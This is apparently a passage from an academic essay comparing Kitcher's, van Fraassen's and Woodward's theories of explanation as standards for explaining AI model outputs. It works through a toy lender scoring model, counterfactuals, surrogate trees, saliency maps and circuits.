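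Kitcher also uses ideal questions to explain why scientists stop asking some questions and keep asking others. Before Darwin, biologists could explain what an organ was for by citing its benefits, because the benefits were evidence of a creator's intentions. After Darwin, the same answer gave information about natural selection, so biologists kept asking the question. Scientists stopped asking it in fields where they found neither design nor selection. By similar reasoning, we can ask what a part of a trained network is for. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error, so a part's usefulness is evidence of how it came to be there.

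### A fault in the construction

Kitcher's definition gives the wrong result for some contrasts. In the earlier example, a lender's model scores three decisions using income $i$ and debt $d$ (both in units of £10,000) and missed payments $m$. The model declined an applicant with $i = 3$, $d = 2$ and $m = 2$. Her debt helps explain why it did not approve her, but not why it did not refer her.

But Kitcher's ideal answer has to derive that the model declined her, which means showing that decline also beat approve. Its margin over approve is

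$$2d + 3m - 2i = 2d + 6 - 6 = 2d$$

Without any debt, the two scores would tie, so the derivation needs her debt as a premise. By Kitcher's definition, "Because you owe £20,000" therefore answers the question about referral. Lipton's objection to treating "P rather than Q" as "P and not Q" applies here.

One remedy is to derive only that decline outscored refer, which follows from $2m > i$ and does not depend on her debt. Another is to keep Kitcher's derivation but choose among its premises using van Fraassen's idea of favouring. This would select her missed payments, which favour decline over refer, but not her debt, which does not.

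The definition is loose in two other ways. First, any step of a derivation can serve as an actual answer, even the last one, which only repeats what happened. Kitcher could fix this by accepting only premises as answers. Second, the definition doesn't let the questioner specify what kind of fact she wants, although his parallel definition for causal explanations does. As a result, an engineer who asks what set off the warping and one who asks what made it possible count as asking the same question.

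### What van Fraassen would reject

Van Fraassen denies that a theory has any explanatory power "as such". He points out that people also use theories to control things, but nobody talks about a theory's "control power". In his view, explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context, and the context determines what is relevant. For Kitcher, context determines the contrast and which part of the derivation to mention, but unification determines which facts are relevant.

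Lloyd and Anderson raise a related objection to Railton's complete explanations. They think a short answer can fully explain something in the context where someone asks for it, so it need not be part of a longer explanation. They conclude that for an empiricist, a complete explanation that goes beyond current theories is "useless metaphysical baggage", since even realists rely on current theories in practice.

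Lloyd and Anderson's objection counts less against E(K), which depends on what a community accepts now, than against Kitcher's further claim that correct explanations are those that would survive in the limit of inquiry. Lloyd and Anderson themselves allow a pragmatist to include a complete explanation that is part of accepted theory. The objection is also weaker for AI models than for nature, because anyone with a model's weights can already write out a complete derivation of an output, though we still lack a shorter account that people can use.

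### A joint test for explanations of models

Kitcher's construction suggests a test for XAI. An answer to a user's contrastive question is adequate when it is true of the model, favours what happened over the foil, and is part of an account of the model. That account must use few patterns to answer many such questions correctly, including questions about other inputs and other foils.

For Kitcher, a derivation can explain why a lender refused an applicant even though her beliefs do not include the lender's formulas. He counts a question as acceptable "in the extended sense" if its answer uses premises or patterns that people would rationally accept once they had them. The lender must therefore have an account that others can check, but the applicant does not have to know it beforehand or hear all of it.

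**A counterfactual for one applicant**, such as "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have been referred," handles the contrast well because it includes a foil and a fact that makes the difference. By itself, it covers only one other case. It becomes part of a unifying account if the lender can also give the rule behind it, that the model ranks declining above referring whenever $2m > i$.

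A global surrogate tree covers many outputs, and a reader can find a foil by looking for the branch that leads to the other decision. But the tree may branch on something the model doesn't use. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use postcodes, but the tree does because people in some areas miss more payments. The tree could correctly predict a refusal and still give a false reason for it. We can check whether the postcode affects the model's decision by changing it on the application and running the model again.

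A saliency map specifies no foil and covers only one output. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, points out that when a map highlights a shovel, people tend to think of the highlighted area as a shovel, though the model may be responding to its colour, its shape or some combination. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reported that a classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but got it right when the shovel was red or blue. A map could have highlighted the shovel, but the comparison showed that colour made the difference.

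A circuit that recurs across inputs can meet both standards. An induction head, for example, looks for what followed the current word earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned only Doctor Okafor, the head helps to explain why a language model continues "Doctor" with "Okafor" rather than "Smith". The same template applies to many other texts. If the story has also mentioned Doctor Smith, the template supports both names, so the explanation needs another fact. Buijsman cites the philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan, who require a model of a mechanism to capture the internal details that are relevant to the fact being explained as against its alternative. Researchers can test for this by switching off the head and measuring whether the odds of "Okafor" against "Smith" fall.

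| Explanation | Answers "Why P rather than Q?" | Part of a unifying account | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual for one applicant | Yes, for the foil it names | Only with a rule that covers other applicants | Adequate if the rule is available and true |
| Global surrogate tree | Only where its branches follow what the model uses | Yes, for the outputs it matches | Adequate where both have been checked |
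| Saliency map | No | No | Inadequate, but useful for finding faults |
| Recurring circuit | Yes, if it favours P over Q | Yes, for the inputs that fit its template | Adequate for its share of the output |

### True answers that suggest incompatible rules

Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest one. But people tend to look for a rule behind the examples. Michael Chromik and colleagues found in 2021 that users generalised from collections of local explanations, usually incorrectly.

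The lender's model shows how this can happen. The applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got a referral with one missed payment instead of two. She may conclude that one missed payment is acceptable. Another applicant earns £10,000, owes £20,000 and has missed one payment. The model scored him 3 for decline, 2 for refer and −2 for approve, so it declined him too. He learns that he would have got a referral with no missed payments, and may conclude that even one is too many.

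The two rules conflict, even though both counterfactuals are true. The rule $2m > i$ removes the conflict. It sets the limit at one and a half missed payments for her and half of one for him, so she can miss one payment and stay within her limit, while he can miss none. Van Fraassen's standard gives no reason to look for this rule, since each applicant already has a good answer. Kitcher's standard does, because a single pattern with different numbers yields both results.

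Software often produces rules that fail in this way. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) tested whether every possible input that fits a rule gets the decision the rule predicts. On the Adult dataset, 97.4% of the rules from MinSetCover, a method that checks rules only against cases in the database, failed this test. About 87% of the rules from another method, Anchor, also failed.

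The paper also proves that rules and counterfactuals are duals, so each can help find the other. For the lender, an income of £30,000 with two missed payments always rules out a referral. Any change that gets such an applicant a referral must therefore alter her income or her missed payments. Conversely, a counterfactual that altered neither would prove the rule false. The paper's programs use a counterfactual search to build rules, and all their rules passed the test. The more modest *Local and Regional Counterfactual Rules* (2022) extends a counterfactual rule from one case to a region of similar cases, and attaches a probability that following the rule will change the decision.

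Sometimes the conflict is in the model. In a credit example from *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020), one method's advice was to pay 30–59 days late less often but 60–89 days late more often. The advice is absurd, but it may accurately describe what would change the model's decision. If so, a unifying account of the model has to include it, even though leaving it out would give a better theory of credit.

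A theorem in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper 2026) may seem to show a deeper conflict between the two standards. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can meet three conditions at once: always providing a non-empty explanation, giving the same explanations to all cases with the same decision, and building each explanation only from facts about the case. Their example is a classifier that suggests where to take a friend. It chooses the cinema on a freezing day for someone who likes reading, and also on a mild day for someone who likes skiing. The two cases have no facts in common, so no explanation built from the facts of one can apply to the other. A similar result holds if explanations must consist only of changes to the case.

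But Kitcher requires only that the explanations of both cases share a pattern, which each can fill in differently. The classifier chooses the beach if it is hot, the mountain if it is either mild and the friend likes climbing, or freezing and the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. Both trips to the cinema follow from that rule. The theorem does constrain anyone who wants to give the same list of reasons for every refusal, as a bank might well prefer to do.

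### Buijsman's generalisations

Buijsman favours neither theory in his survey, but elsewhere he defends a third, the *manipulationist* account. It comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that X causes Y if an intervention that changes X would change Y. On this account, an explanation needs a generalisation about how Y depends on X, and the actual value of X. The generalisation must give the actual outcome and correctly give a different outcome for at least one changed value of X. For the lender, the generalisation is that the model ranks declining above referring when $2m > i$. The actual values are two missed payments and an income of £30,000. With one missed payment, the rule correctly gives a referral.

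This definition requires both a pattern and a contrast, although one changed case is enough to satisfy it. It excludes a counterfactual alone, which has no generalisation, and a rule that covers only refusals, which never gives a different outcome. Manipulationists then rank an explanation as deeper if it uses more abstract variables, covers a broader range of cases or is more accurate. "The picture is mostly yellow" is more abstract than a list of pixel values, and would explain more of the classifier's mistakes about bananas if it were true. One explanation can also cover several models. "The label went with an irrelevant feature in the training data" explains why one classifier used snow to identify wolves and another used anglers' fingers to identify tench, the fish they were holding.

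This is a simpler theory of how to explain a model's outputs than Kitcher's or van Fraassen's. It takes causation for granted, which Kitcher wanted to avoid, but that matters little when we can change an input and run the model again. It gets the direction of explanation right, since changing the income on the form can change the decision, but changing the decision does not change the income. It also excludes irrelevant facts, such as the capital of France, without needing a theory of unification.

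The manipulationist account still needs help with the matters that the other two theories address. A change to some other outcome satisfies its definition, and only the questioner can say whether she cares about referral or approval. Abstraction also needs a limit. Laura Franklin-Hall observed that a pigeon trained to peck at red also pecks at "something stimulating", if that means anything red, or food, or a tickle on the chin. Manipulationists exclude this by requiring variables to be specific, much as Kitcher bans patchwork predicates, but they have no rule for trading breadth against accuracy. A table of every input and its output would answer every what-if question about a model perfectly, yet it would be as long as the behaviour it was meant to explain. Counting the questions answered would not penalise the table for its length, as measuring description length would.

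### Yao's four kinds of explanation

A single test may be a mistake if people want different things from XAI. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four kinds of explanation, each with its own standard of success:

- *diagnostic* explanations identify what inside a model contributed to a particular output
- *expectation* explanations describe how a model generally behaves
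- *explication* explanations make an output understandable to a particular person
- *role* explanations justify using a model in its social setting

Yao classes saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values as diagnostic. By that standard, a saliency map succeeds if it correctly shows which pixels mattered, even if it doesn't describe the whole model. Yao also relies on Woodward's account of causes, so Yao and Buijsman disagree less than they seem to. Buijsman thinks such maps are useful but not proper explanations, and Yao recommends calling these methods "AI Model Diagnostics" to avoid giving them too much authority.

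Yao thinks the four kinds of explanation are related. An explication depends on an accurate diagnosis, because an explanation that an applicant finds clear still has to match the mechanism that produced the output. The joint test adds a link between explication and expectation, which correspond roughly to van Fraassen's standard and Kitcher's, respectively. This link is worth requiring when a person will use an answer to decide what to do next, as the two applicants did when they drew opposite conclusions about missed payments. An engineer who only wants to know whether a classifier used the hospital's label doesn't need it.

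The joint test does not cover role explanations. Yao draws an analogy with a wrong prescription. Learning that a doctor wrote it shows that the right sort of person was prescribing, but not what went wrong. Likewise, a perfect account of the error would not establish who ought to be allowed to prescribe. An applicant who asks why a model rather than a person is deciding on her loan needs an answer about the bank, not facts about her income, debt or missed payments.
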